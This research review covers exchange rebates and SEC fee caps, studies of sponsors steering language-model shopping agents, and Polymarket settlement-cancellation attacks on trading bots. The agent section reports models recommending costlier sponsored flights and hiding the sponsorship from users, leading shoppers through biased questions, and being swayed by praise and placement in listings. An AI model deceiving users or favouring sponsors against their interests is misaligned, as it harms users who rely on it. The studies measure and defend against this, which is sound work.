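The studies disagree about takers' costs after exchange fees. Malinova and Park found that these costs stayed the same when the rebate was introduced. O'Donoghue found that they fell as the ratio rose, because the spread narrowed more than enough to offset the higher taker fee. The studies also disagree about makers, who according to O'Donoghue earned more after rebates in Toronto but less in the US data.

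Toronto provides better evidence because it had matched stocks and a known date for the fee change. The US fees O'Donoghue studied varied little, with the median taker fee already at the legal maximum of 0.30 cents. Exchanges that kept more of the fee also nearly always had a lower ratio, so the two effects are hard to separate. The earlier US study that found no link between fee structure and quoted spreads had a similar weakness because, as Malinova and Park point out, the fee changes it examined usually altered the total fee as well as the split.

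A retail customer's total cost includes the broker's commission, which neither study could observe, and models disagree about whether a larger taker fee and rebate raise or lower that total. In O'Donoghue's model, they lead brokers to raise commissions by more than the spread narrows, partly because professional market makers collect many of the rebates. Some investors then stop trading. Brolley and Malinova's model predicts that total cost falls. O'Donoghue found fewer orders of both kinds when the ratio was higher, which fits O'Donoghue's model, but a drop in orders at one exchange could also mean that brokers sent them elsewhere.

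### Rebates that grow with volume

O'Donoghue used each exchange's basic rates, meaning its highest fee and smallest rebate. Large brokers got better rates, because exchanges pay higher rebates to brokers that bring them more volume during the month.

Such volume tiers can make a few extra orders very valuable. Suppose an exchange pays a broker 0.20 cents a share if its waiting orders trade 100 million shares in a month, and 0.25 cents on every share if the total reaches 110 million. The broker earns $200,000 for 100 million shares and $275,000 for 110 million, so the last 10 million shares bring in $75,000, or 0.75 cents each, three times the advertised 0.25 cents. A broker that keeps its rebates has a strong reason to send those orders to the same exchange even if they would fill sooner elsewhere.

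In *Is Equity Market Exchange Structure Anti-Competitive?*, Spatt (2020) argues that tiers worsen the conflict between brokers and customers and protect established exchanges. In the example, a new exchange that wanted the last 10 million shares would have to beat 0.75 cents a share. Exchanges mostly set the thresholds as a percentage of total market volume. A small broker may never reach them, so it has a reason to send its orders through a larger broker. Three members of Congress made a similar complaint about small brokers in 2020.

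Spatt also points out that there was less competition than the number of exchanges suggests. In 2020, three companies owned 12 of the 16 US stock exchanges and handled more than 95% of exchange trading. Some of their top rebates exceeded the largest fee they could legally charge a taker. In May 2018, for instance, the highest rebate was 0.305 cents at Nasdaq and 0.32 cents at BATS. An exchange can afford to lose money on such trades because more trading makes its market data and fast connections more valuable, and no one else can sell those. Nasdaq has suggested that its largest client receives more in rebates than it pays for trading, data and connections combined.

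Volume discounts are common in other industries, and Spatt's case rests on economic reasoning about published price schedules. A direct test would check whether brokers redirect orders late in the month when they are just short of a threshold. Outsiders can't easily run this test because exchanges publish their tiers but don't disclose which broker reached which one. The same secrecy makes a router harder to exploit, because a fast trader who knows the price list still doesn't know how far a particular broker is from the next tier.

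### The experiment that never ran

The US cap on taker fees also limits the rebates those fees fund. The cap was 0.30 cents for stocks priced at $1 or more and 0.3% of the price for cheaper ones, according to *SEC Revises Tick Size, Access Fees and Round Lot Definition*, a summary by the law firm Katten. O'Donoghue reports that Nasdaq collected $976 million in taker fees in 2012 and paid out $854 million in rebates.

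In December 2018 the SEC adopted a pilot to test the effects of fees and rebates. As Spatt describes it, the SEC would have left one group of stocks alone, imposed a tighter fee cap on a second and banned rebates in a third. The three large exchange companies sued. On June 16, 2020, the federal appeals court in Washington overturned the pilot, ruling that the SEC had exceeded its authority. Spatt reads the opinion as suggesting that Congress had not authorized such an experiment and that the SEC had not adequately weighed its costs and benefits.

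The ruling ended the best chance to learn whether removing rebates changes where brokers send orders. The stocks would have been chosen at random, so an exchange's choice of stocks could not have skewed the results. Because the ban would have applied at competing exchanges, makers and brokers could not have moved to a rival to keep collecting rebates, as they could in 2015. If brokers had then moved customers' waiting orders to exchanges where they filled sooner, that would have been close to proof that rebates had influenced the brokers' choices. The ban would also have tested the main defense of rebates, that quotes would be worse without them. The stocks with a tighter cap could have shown whether a smaller payment was enough to remove most of the distortion.

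Researchers could not have used the pilot to learn how commissions would change if rebates disappeared everywhere, because a broker charges the same commission for a stock in the rebate group as for any other.

### A lower cap, still waiting

On September 18, 2024, the SEC lowered the cap without the pilot's evidence. Its final rule, *Regulation NMS* (2024), cuts the maximum fee to 0.10 cents a share for stocks priced at $1 or more, and to 0.1% of the price for cheaper ones. It also lets some stocks trade in half-cent steps instead of whole cents. The two changes are linked because a fee of 0.30 cents would equal 60% of a half-cent improvement in price. Gensler (2024), then the SEC's chair, said in *Statement on Minimum Price Increments, Access Fee Caps, Round Lots, and Odd-Lots* that the new rules would make markets more competitive, efficient and fair.

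Cboe, which owns several exchanges, and other petitioners challenged parts of the rule in the same appeals court. SEC's *Order Granting Temporary Exemptive Relief* (2026) gives the official history of what followed:

| Date | What happened to the lower cap |
|---|---|
| December 12, 2024 | The SEC suspended it while the case continued |
| October 14, 2025 | The court rejected the challenge |
| October 31, 2025 | The SEC postponed compliance to November 2026 |
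| June 11, 2026 | The SEC postponed compliance again, to the first business day of November 2027 |

As of December 2026, exchanges can still charge takers up to 0.30 cents a share. The lower cap has survived in court, but exchanges do not have to comply with it yet.

The rule also requires exchanges to set fees and rebates that traders can determine when a trade happens, and neither the 2024 suspension nor the June 2026 order covers that requirement. A rebate that depends on the current month's total volume cannot meet it, because the total isn't known until the month ends. An exchange could still base its tiers on an earlier month's volume, so that a broker would know its rate when it routed an order. But the broker would have a reason to favor that exchange, because this month's orders would count toward next month's rebate.

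The second delay followed a narrower request that the exchange MEMX made in February 2026. MEMX (2026) proposes keeping the 0.30-cent cap for stocks that trade in whole cents and setting a 0.15-cent cap for those that move to half cents. Both caps equal 30% of the price step. MEMX said this would give the SEC time to decide how to regulate fees while it reconsidered other trading rules. The SEC took no position on the request when it postponed the cap for everyone.

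Nasdaq, Cboe and the New York Stock Exchange all supported a broader delay, as did brokers through their trade association, SIFMA. SIFMA's *Supplemental Request for Immediate Extension* (2026) urged the SEC to act at once, and the SEC's order quotes SIFMA's warning that too many system changes in one year could cause errors and "routing instability". SIFMA also wanted the SEC to review fee caps, price steps and related trading rules together, so that firms would not have to rebuild their systems twice.

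The investor advocacy group Better Markets (2026) objected to MEMX's request, arguing that granting it would in effect raise what investors pay to trade. The fee itself would rise, but the Toronto results suggest that better quotes could offset much of the increase for takers. Brokers disagreed about the request, and Joseph Saluzzi, a partner at the brokerage Themis Trading, wrote to oppose it.

Academics disagree about whether the SEC should go further. Angel, Harris and Spatt recommended that it either ban maker-taker pricing or make brokers pass fees and rebates on to customers and judge best execution by prices after fees. Malinova, Park and Ryan Riordan saw no reason for a ban, because fast traders pass much of the rebate back to takers by quoting better prices. They preferred giving investors better information about the quality of their trades, with fees included.

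The SEC may still change the cap before it takes effect. On June 11, 2026, the day of the second delay, the SEC (2026) proposed to repeal Rule 611, which requires exchanges to honor the best displayed price and is part of the reason for capping fees. Without the rule, an order router could compare prices after fees and skip an expensive exchange. Repeal would do less to reduce the conflict over waiting orders, since Rule 611 doesn't govern where brokers post them.

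SEC chairman Paul Atkins told staff in June to review the fee caps and price steps by the end of the year, according to a statement that Mondo Visione reposted. In October, Jamie Selway, who directs the SEC's trading division, called the decision on Rule 611 "a Q1 event in all likelihood", meaning early 2027. *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter, also quotes Selway as saying that staff would make recommendations on fee caps at the same time.

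If the 0.10-cent cap takes effect in November 2027, researchers will see a large fee change on a known date, but it will apply to every stock at once, leaving none at the old cap for comparison. Under MEMX's version, stocks that trade in whole cents would keep the 0.30-cent cap and could serve as a comparison group. But the stocks with the lower cap would start trading in half cents at the same time, and that alone could change how traders quote.

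## Language-model agents and paid recommendations

The SEC's pilot would have removed rebates from some stocks and kept them for others. Researchers can run that kind of comparison on a language model whenever they like, by giving it the same purchasing task many times and changing one thing. In some experiments, they instruct the model to favor a seller who pays the operator. In others, they keep the instructions neutral and change what the model sees, as an outsider could by rewording a listing or buying a better place on the page.

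An experiment that instructs a model to favor a sponsor mostly tests obedience, because any payment has already influenced the operator before the experiment begins. If a booking site tells its assistant to favor an airline and the assistant does so, it is following its operator's settings, much like a trading bot whose owner set the distance from the midpoint in a configuration file.

### A sponsored flight at twice the price

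Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants. They wrote a system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator provides and users normally don't see, which said that certain airlines paid the site a commission and suggested, but did not require, that the model prioritize them. A user then asked for help choosing between a sponsoring airline's flight and another that cost about half as much. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user, and picked the sponsors at random so that a model's bias for or against an airline would not skew the results.

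Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. In a second test, the user asked to book a specific flight on an airline that was not a sponsor. Wu and colleagues counted how often the model brought up a sponsored alternative, and how often it then failed to mention the sponsorship. The table gives the results for five of the newer models. The ranges cover different reasoning settings and types of user.

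| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight | Interrupted a purchase with one | Hid the sponsorship when it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 100% | 35–38% |
| Qwen-3 Next | 70% | 31–99% | 61–76% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–94% | 81–99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 66–93% | 65–74% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 56–90% | 95–100% |

The interruption rate for Claude 4.5 Opus is uncertain because the paper's text gives 28% for poorer users and 50% for richer ones, well below the figures in its table.

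A single score would hide these differences. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the expensive flight least often, but it almost never disclosed the sponsorship when it mentioned a sponsored flight. Grok 4.1 Fast pushed sponsored flights hardest and disclosed the sponsorship most often. None of the models made a false statement about a flight. Of these five, only Qwen-3 Next often left out the price, so most users could have seen that the sponsored flight cost more.

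Models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to users who seemed well off (64% of the time, on average) than to users who seemed poor (49%). But they did not always protect poorer users. In a separate test, GPT-5.1 recommended a sponsored payday lender to 71% of users in financial trouble.

Telling a model to consider only the customer's interests usually reduced sponsored recommendations, but it increased them for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini, which often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time under that instruction. Operators who want to protect customers therefore have to test the instruction on the model they use.

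The setup is more like a travel site or shop that adds its own instructions to a model than like the best-known chatbots. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, reviewed companies' public documents as of May 2026 and found that the major assistants with paid ads labeled them and kept them visually separate from the answer. OpenAI said ads in ChatGPT did not influence its answers, and Anthropic said Claude would carry no ads.

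### How much the commission matters

If models responded to money, a larger commission should lead to more sponsored recommendations. Wu and colleagues tested this by telling the models the commission rate (1%, 10% or 20%) and the user's wealth. They then fitted the results to the formula

log-odds of a sponsored recommendation = α + β · (cheaper fare − sponsored fare) / wealth + γ · (commission rate × sponsored fare).

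The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance that the model recommends the sponsored flight divided by the chance that it doesn't. The model's default leaning is α, its sensitivity to the user's extra cost is β, and its sensitivity to the operator's commission is γ. For most models that reasoned before answering, γ was close to zero. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, had a γ of 0.01 and a β of 2.57.

Wu and colleagues caution that a model that already recommends the sponsor nearly every time has little room to respond to a higher commission. *Just Ask for a Table*, a replication by Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), suggests that this does not fully explain the lack of response. When the user had $5,000, GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, recommended the sponsored flight 71% of the time at both a 1% and a 20% commission, even though the rate had plenty of room to rise or fall. The user's wealth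 had a much larger effect. At a 10% commission, the model recommended the sponsored flight 10% of the time to a user with $500 and 88% of the time to one with $200,000.

These models responded to the request to favor a sponsor but largely ignored how much the sponsor paid, whereas an order router programmed to seek the largest rebate would respond to every change in an exchange's price list. If newer models behave the same way, an airline gains little by offering a higher commission once the operator has written the prompt. However, both teams left the request in place while they varied the commission. To better test whether models respond to money, researchers could tell them about the commission without asking them to favor anyone.

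### One sentence from the user

Maier and colleagues also repeated the main flight test on 12 models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The rate of sponsored recommendations ranged from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. They then added a short request to the user's message.

| What the user added | Ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
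|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel advisor | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favor sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List the flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The paper's title credits the table, but the request for a table also included an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. That instruction alone cut the rate to 2.4% in the open-weight models, so it may account for most of their improvement. The table seems to have made more difference to GPT-4o, which still recommended the sponsored flight 13% of the time with the instruction alone but never did when also asked for the table.

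A rule like this works when the user mainly cares about price. A user who also cares about comfort, reliability or arrival time can't as easily reduce the choice to one sentence, and has to know about the problem before asking for the table. Still, the user's instruction was a stronger defense than the operator's. When Maier and colleagues used the system prompt to tell GPT-4o to serve only the customer, its sponsored rate fell from 45% to 26%.

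The replication also casts doubt on the precise rates in these studies, because both teams used a language model to classify the replies. GPT-4o classified 47% of the open-weight models' replies as recommending the sponsored flight, while GPT-4o mini classified 71% of the same replies that way. The share judged to hide the sponsorship varied even more, from 33% with GPT-4o to 5% with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. The figures for the added requests are more reliable, because their averages across the open-weight models differed by less than five percentage points between judges.

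### Leading questions and assigned roles

A sponsor can also influence a recommendation through the questions an assistant asks beforehand. Li (2026) tested this in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* with gpt-6-sol, a newer model than those in the flight experiments. Each case had two products with different strengths and a simulated shopper whose preferences Li had fixed in advance. The model asked the shopper one question. A separate recommender, which was not told which product was sponsored, then chose a product based on the answer.

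When Li told gpt-6-sol that the platform would benefit from a sale of one product but that it should remain helpful, it made the same choices in all 40 cases as it did with no sponsor. When Li told it to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out the rival's, it chose the sponsored product 70% of the time, up from 40%. The shopper did worse in 12 cases and better in none. A judge model checked 20 of these recommendations and found all of them consistent with what the shopper had said, so an audit of the final answer alone would have missed the problem.

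The first result is only weak evidence that newer models resist a mild commercial hint. Li applied the hint to a question, while Wu and colleagues applied theirs to the recommendation itself, and all 40 cases followed one artificial pattern. Running the flight test on gpt-6-sol would give better evidence.

An operator may also be able to shift an agent's choices by telling it whom it works for. In experiments, agents tend to avoid items marked "Sponsored". *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Davood Wadi and Yu Ma found this tendency weakens when the system prompt says the agent works for a booking platform. Someone searching an operator's prompts for sponsors' names could miss this influence.

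### Listings written for agents

Sellers who don't control an agent's instructions can still influence its choices through their own listings. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, studied how agents choose software tools, such as a weather service or an email sender, from registries where each provider describes its own product. Wang gave two small OpenAI models pairs of listings that were identical except that one included praise, such as "A world-class weather forecast tool". Four kinds of praise together raised the share of trials in which the model picked the praised tool by 44 percentage points for GPT-5.4-nano and 43 for GPT-5.4-mini. Adding a checkable specification increased a tool's selection about as much as adding a single superlative.

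Praise also led the models to pick tools that could not do the job. Some tools had numerical limits that were too small, such as a 5-megabyte cap on files when the user needed to send 300 megabytes. GPT-5.4-nano picked such a tool in 16% of trials without praise and 51% with it. For GPT-5.4-mini, the rate rose from zero to 21%. But neither model ever picked a tool that covered the wrong region or language, however much the tool was praised. When Wang put the limits in separate data fields and removed the sales text, GPT-5.4-nano chose correctly on numerical limits 88% of the time, up from 49% when the weaker tool was praised.

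Wang describes the main results, which cover only two small models, as provisional until outside raters have checked the praise phrases. A looser, exploratory test found that sales language helped in all five models tried, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, where the effect was smaller.

A listing's position also affects whether models choose it. When the two listings were identical, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini both favored the first, by 72 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 favored the second. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) had 28 models choose among real New York hotels and found that some of the weaker ones tended to pick whichever hotel was in a particular position in the list. Whoever controls the order of the list can exploit this bias, but only if they know which model is reading the list.

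Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured what such influence is worth to a seller. They gave GPT-4o two equivalent products, added a sentence such as "Recommended by audio experts" to one listing, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. At equal prices, the model chose the product with the added sentence at least 95% of the time for each of six kinds of wording, but the price increase needed to offset the wording ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. On $100 headphones, the strongest wording would offset an extra $21.40. The user may lose less than this premium, because a true claim about popularity or expert approval can be useful information.

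### Paid placement in simulated stores

In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) tested agents on the whole process of shopping. They built nine simulated marketplaces and set tasks in which exactly one product met every requirement and was best on every preference the user had stated. Each agent shopped in two versions of the same store, which had the same products and prices and gave no false facts. One version had no commercial influence, while the other used eight common sales techniques, including sponsored placement, countdown-style urgency and fees that appear late, to promote randomly chosen products other than the best one.

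Across five model families, agents bought the best product 78.6% of the time in the neutral store and 17.3% of the time in the other. When GPT-5.6-Sol had little time to reason and faced one technique at a time, sponsored placement reduced its share of best purchases the most, from 100% to 63.3%. All eight techniques together reduced it to 51.7%. With more reasoning, the same model bought the best product 90% of the time even when it faced all eight.

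More reasoning didn't help in a larger store. With 2,112 products spread over 88 pages of results, GPT-5.6-Sol bought the best product 90% of the time when the store was neutral, but in none of 50 attempts when the store was not neutral. Every time it failed, it had stopped on the first page. A seller who knows that agents stop there knows to buy a position on that page.

Sponsored placement affects how agents judge a product as well as whether they notice it. Li and colleagues moved one inferior product from its normal position to a sponsored slot near the top of the page. The number of agents that looked at it rose from 45 of 60 to all 60, and the number that bought it from none to 48. Greater visibility alone doesn't explain the increase in purchases, because many agents had seen the product in its old position and rejected it.

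The researchers then made GPT-5.6-Sol write down the user's criteria before it browsed and gave it a tool for checking its decision before it paid. In the large store, it then made the best purchase 80% of the time, up from zero. A prompt with similar advice but without the written criteria or the checking tool raised the rate only to 13.3%.

Li and colleagues call their main test a stress test, not an estimate of how often agents fail on real platforms, because it uses all eight techniques at once. They say each technique reflects documented commercial practice. No seller paid for placement in the simulation, but it measures how agents respond to what a payment buys, which is what matters when the agent never learns about the payment.

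### A census of paid content in tools

The researchers in these experiments wrote the ads themselves, but Pouryousef and colleagues looked for ads in tools that agents can already use. They studied servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. An MCP server sends the agent a description of each tool. The model chooses a tool, fills in the request, and reads the server's reply. A shopping server could put a sponsored product at the top of that reply, and the user would learn about the payment only if the model mentioned it.

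In November 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues collected server addresses from ad networks, software registries, web security certificates, 41 MCP directories and settings files that programmers had posted on GitHub. They contacted 332,130 addresses, and 101,363 responded without requiring a login. The researchers then called tools that appeared only to read data, using queries written by a language model, and got usable results from 79,892 servers. Automated checks flagged possible ads, and language models reviewed a sample of flagged and unflagged servers.

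Evidence of ads appeared on 579 servers, or 0.57% of the open endpoints. Of these, 495 disclosed advertising in their descriptions, 226 returned ads in their results, and 142 did both. Ads were even rarer in tools that users download and run on their own computers, appearing in 52 of 122,656 packages.

The true number of servers that return ads is probably higher than the 226 Pouryousef and colleagues confirmed. Another 159,724 endpoints required credentials, and the two largest directories blocked the researchers' crawler. They also skipped tools that change data or handle private information, and sent most of the others only one query. One query can miss ads, since many of the 171 tools in a follow-up test returned different ads when the topic changed or the user expressed an intention to buy. Using the reviewed sample, the researchers estimate that about 496 servers return ads.

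That is only 0.56% of the servers the estimate covers. But the census didn't measure how often agents use each server, and one popular shopping server could show ads to more agents than hundreds of obscure ones.

### Who places the ads

Pouryousef and colleagues identified 173 ad networks that target AI agents, but only ten servers mentioned one in their descriptions. Server operators inserted 54% of the 5,163 distinct ads in the sample themselves, while outside services supplied 4%. The researchers could not tell who had placed the other 42%. Ads that operators insert are the easiest to trace, so ad networks may account for a larger share than these figures suggest.

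Most of the ads were affiliate links, which pay the server's owner a commission if the user buys something. The researchers counted 2,954 affiliate ads on 97 servers, compared with 197 sponsored items on nine servers. An owner can attach an affiliate link to a result that the server would have returned anyway, so the payment may not have changed what the agent saw. Inserting a sponsored item does change what the agent sees. The 0.57% figure therefore measures paid content, and the share of servers where payment alters an agent's choices could be much smaller.

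Only 9.3% of ads had an explicit sponsored label. Of the ad links, 64.9% hid their destination, most often behind a redirect on the server owner's site, so an agent would have to open the link to see where it led. The ads changed with the user's query, but each tool disclosed the same amount whatever the query.

### A label for each paid item

Pouryousef and colleagues propose adding a standard label to MCP for each paid item. It would state that the item is sponsored, who the advertiser is, why the server selected it, what the commercial relationship is and where the link leads. The user's software would show this information next to the item, regardless of the model's answer. They want the label in MCP itself because a rule adopted only by ad networks would miss most of the ads the researchers could trace.

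Server owners would have to label their own ads, and those who did might lose business. In Wang's exploratory test, a "Sponsored" label made four of five models pick the promoted tool less often, by 26 to 34 percentage points. An owner who left off the label would avoid that loss. Pouryousef and colleagues suggest that directories and users' software could compare the labels with the links. This would catch an unlabeled link with a visible affiliate code, but not a private deal with an advertiser.

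Labels may also help people less than they help agents. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. People chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time with the search engine and 61.2% of the time with a chatbot instructed to promote those books. When the researchers warned participants and labeled the sponsored books, people using the chatbot still chose one 55.5% of the time, which was not a statistically significant drop.

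### What users lose

None of these studies measures how much money real users have lost. The travelers in the flight experiments and the shopper in Li and colleagues' test were imaginary, and Li and colleagues counted how many times the best purchase was missed, not how much money that lost. In Maier and colleagues' version of the flight experiment, the sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other $500 to $700. At the midpoints of these ranges, a user who bought the sponsored flight would pay $750 more, and a 10% commission would earn the booking site $135. How often users would follow such a recommendation is unknown.

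Salvi and colleagues came closest to measuring a loss when they let participants keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot. The chatbot therefore changed which books people chose, but people did not clearly value those books less.

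That result may not apply to ordinary advertising. Salvi and colleagues chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse on average than the others. Participants also did not pay for the books. A real seller might pay for promotion because its product is more expensive or less attractive than a rival's.

The experiments and the census are consistent if language models are easy to steer but few public tools yet contain paid content that could steer them. The census doesn't measure how common steering is elsewhere. A booking site's instructions to its assistant are private, like many of the rebates that media companies paid to ad agencies, so a search of public servers would not find those instructions.

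## Attacks on trading bots at Polymarket

Polymarket's trades settle on a public blockchain, where anyone can examine them. In *The Ghosts of Polymarket*, Yiming Shen and four colleagues used those records to study traders who deliberately made their own trades fail. Some of the accounts involved also collected liquidity rewards, but the study does not show whether such rewards made other people's bots easier to attack.

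### Trades that can still fail

According to Polymarket's *Order Lifecycle*, the company matches orders on its own system and then settles them through smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. Matching this way is fast, and users keep their money in their own wallets until a trade settles. The blockchain, Polygon, processes a new batch of transactions about every two seconds.

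Polymarket reports a match to both traders immediately. At settlement, the smart contract checks again that each side can pay or deliver, and that each wallet accepts what it is sent. If any check fails, the whole trade is void. Shen and colleagues call the result a ghost fill, because a trader sees a completed order (a fill) that then disappears.

Polymarket's *Trades Overview* tells programmers to wait for settlement, but prices can change during the wait. Suppose a bot sells 100 contracts and needs to buy 100 elsewhere to offset the risk. The price may rise if it waits a few seconds, but if it buys at once and the sale then fails, it is left holding 100 contracts with no sale to offset them.

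A trader who can make settlement fail can cancel losing bets and keep the winning ones. For example, if a five-minute bitcoin contract has even odds and trades at 50 cents, a buyer of 100 contracts normally stands to gain or lose $50, and so does the seller. If the buyer can cancel whenever the bet loses, the buyer gains $50 half the time and otherwise gets the money back. The seller then loses an average of $25 on what looked like a fair bet.

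Marketplaces for digital collectibles have used similar designs since 2018 with little trouble, because the prices of collectibles rarely change between matching and settlement. A contract in a five-minute bitcoin market can become worthless in that time.

### Deliberate and accidental failures

Shen and colleagues examined every failed settlement from August 15, 2025 to August 15, 2026.

| | All failed settlements | Attributed to deliberate cancellation |
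|---|---|---|
| Number | 2,037,304 | 994,196 |
| Money in the failed trades, counting repeats | $1.83 billion | $1.46 billion |
| Blockchain fees Polymarket paid for them | $177,000 | $162,000 |

Polymarket settled about 1.75 million transactions a day on average, so roughly 0.3% failed over the year. But the failures were heavily concentrated. In the worst hour, on May 4, 2026, 24.3% of settlements failed. Five-minute bitcoin markets were the worst affected.

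To separate deliberate failures from accidents, the researchers identified which check had failed, then looked for an earlier action by one of the traders that explained it. If a wallet was short of money, for example, they found the transaction that had taken its balance below the required amount. They counted the failure as deliberate only if that transaction involved the trader's own account, came after the trader had signed the order, and wasn't just another trade settling. If a wallet refused delivery of the contracts, they counted the failure as deliberate without requiring an earlier action, because an ordinary wallet accepts them.

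These rules exclude some failures that might look suspicious. One market-making bot had 1,103 failed trades because several of its orders matched at once, and it could afford each one but not all of them together. A fault in Polymarket's fee check caused another 21,076 failures.

Two authors checked 1,527 of the attributed failures by hand. They disagreed about six, which a third author resolved, and found no errors. This shows that the rules were applied correctly, but it can't fully establish intent. Someone who posted an order, forgot about it and withdrew money for an innocent reason could still meet the test for a deliberate withdrawal.

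That doubt affects at most a fifth of the attributed failures. Wallets that refused delivery account for the other 80%, and the evidence for those failures is stronger. Of the 6,927 wallets involved, 93.4% had a custom component in the part that handles deliveries, versus one of 285 in a comparison group. A few returned error messages containing the word "griefing".

Some of the failures that the rules did not attribute to anyone may have been attacks. In about 927,000 of these failures, a wallet was short of money, but the researchers could not tie the shortfall to a deliberate withdrawal.

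### What the cancellations were worth

The same order can match and fail many times, so the $1.46 billion in the table greatly overstates the amount at stake. The 994,196 deliberate failures came from 539,843 distinct orders worth $141.3 million. For each order to buy, Shen and colleagues calculated the avoided loss as

amount the buyer would have paid − (number of contracts × final payout per contract).

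The researchers reversed the sign for sell orders. Canceling a purchase of 100 contracts at 60 cents each avoids a $60 loss if the contracts end up worthless, but gives up a $40 gain if they pay $1 each. Adding up these gains and losses, the researchers found that traders who canceled would have lost $103.7 million if their orders had settled, or 73 cents per dollar committed. Random accidents would be unlikely to spare traders such large losses so consistently.

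The figure does not measure the attackers' profit. Nor does it measure what other traders lost compared with an honest market, because many of these orders would never have been placed if their owners had been unable to cancel them. According to MEXC's *Researchers Say Polymarket Design Flaw Allows Traders to Cancel Losing Bets* (2026), the first version of the study, in June, put profits at $1.49 million. The latest version gives no profit for individual accounts, because the gains may go to other accounts or be mixed with ordinary trading income.

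### Canceling bets that lost

Shen and colleagues infer three uses for these cancellations from the markets attackers chose and traders' social media posts. The simplest is to bet on a short-term crypto market and cancel if the bet loses.

One account traded only in five-minute crypto markets, 360 in total, and the researchers recorded 120 deliberate cancellations in them. The account won 286 of the 287 positions it allowed to settle, a rate nobody achieves by predicting five-minute price movements. Cancellation may not explain the whole record, though, because all of the account's matches were timestamped after the outcome was known. The account could also have been trading against people whose bots were slow to withdraw old offers.

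The person on the other side of such a trade, who may be an ordinary bettor or the operator of a market-making bot, is left with only the losing trades.

### Luring arbitrage bots

The second use relies more directly on how a bot will react. An arbitrage bot looks for inconsistent prices. Suppose exactly one of three teams will win a race, so a set of contracts on all three always pays $1. If the contracts cost 50, 30 and 15 cents, the bot can buy 100 sets for $95 and collect $100 whoever wins.

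If the 50-cent offer is fake, that part of the trade fails, and the bot has spent $45 on the other two teams without a guaranteed profit. If it is programmed to sell incomplete sets immediately, and the only bids are 20 cents and 5 cents, it gets $25 back and loses $20. Whoever placed those bids gets the contracts cheaply. If 30 and 15 cents were fair prices, the bot would have lost nothing on average by keeping the contracts, so most of the loss comes from its rule of selling immediately.

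*The Ghosts of Polymarket* describes an attack on a trading bot in the market for a women's speed-skating relay at the 2026 Winter Olympics. Someone used ten wallets to post false trading opportunities across the competing outcomes. The bot built a position, but the other trades it needed failed, and it sold its remaining contracts at a loss. Another wallet, which had already placed a low bid, bought those contracts and later redeemed them for $4,415.37.

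That sum is what the contracts paid out, so the wallet's profit was that sum minus what it paid for them. The study does not give the bot's loss. This is still a clear example of exploitation, but the bot was attracted by an apparent bargain rather than by Polymarket's liquidity rewards. Those go to traders who post offers, and the bot was accepting them.

### Collecting rewards without trading

The third use is to collect Polymarket's liquidity rewards, which don't require a trade. A maker could post an order, earn a score while the order was open, and make the trade fail if someone accepted it.

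Shen and colleagues compared attackers' addresses with Polymarket's reward payments and found that 1,567 of the addresses had received a total of $13,397.65. One address received $4,425.88, a third of the total. Over three days, it caused 466 failed settlements by refusing delivery, and it completed no trades. The other 1,566 addresses received an average of $5.73 each.

The large payment is good evidence of farming. Polymarket was paying for offers that people could trade against, and nobody managed to trade against these. The address probably also reduced honest makers' share of the pool.

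Polymarket has a rule against rewarding offers that nobody has time to accept. In sports markets where takers face a short delay after the game starts, Polymarket counts an order toward rewards only once it has been open for as long as that delay. This ensures that a taker could have matched the order, but not that the trade would have settled. A newer Polymarket program prevents this kind of farming by requiring participants to account for at least 1% of recent maker volume.

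The small payments are harder to interpret. An address that canceled one trade might have earned its few dollars from honest offers at another time. But the researchers had no access to Polymarket's reward scores, and some attackers may have collected rewards through accounts the study did not identify.

Even so, rewards look like a minor motive for the attacks. The researchers linked 47,441 addresses to deliberate cancellations, and only about 3% of them received any rewards. Those rewards totaled less than what spfunctions listed for two NBA games.

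### Did rewards make other bots easier to attack?

The farming evidence concerns the attackers' rewards, but rewards may also have put the victims' bots at risk. A bot that quotes close to the midpoint until the last seconds of a five-minute market is a convenient counterparty for someone who plans to cancel losing bets. Without a reward, its operator might have set it to quote farther from the midpoint or stop earlier.

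This is only a hypothesis. Shen and colleagues recorded each market's reward settings but did not test whether rewards had changed the victims' quotes. Finding more attacks in markets with larger rewards would not be enough to confirm it. Attackers prefer busy, fast markets because prices there change before settlement, and Polymarket may put larger rewards in the same markets for unrelated reasons.

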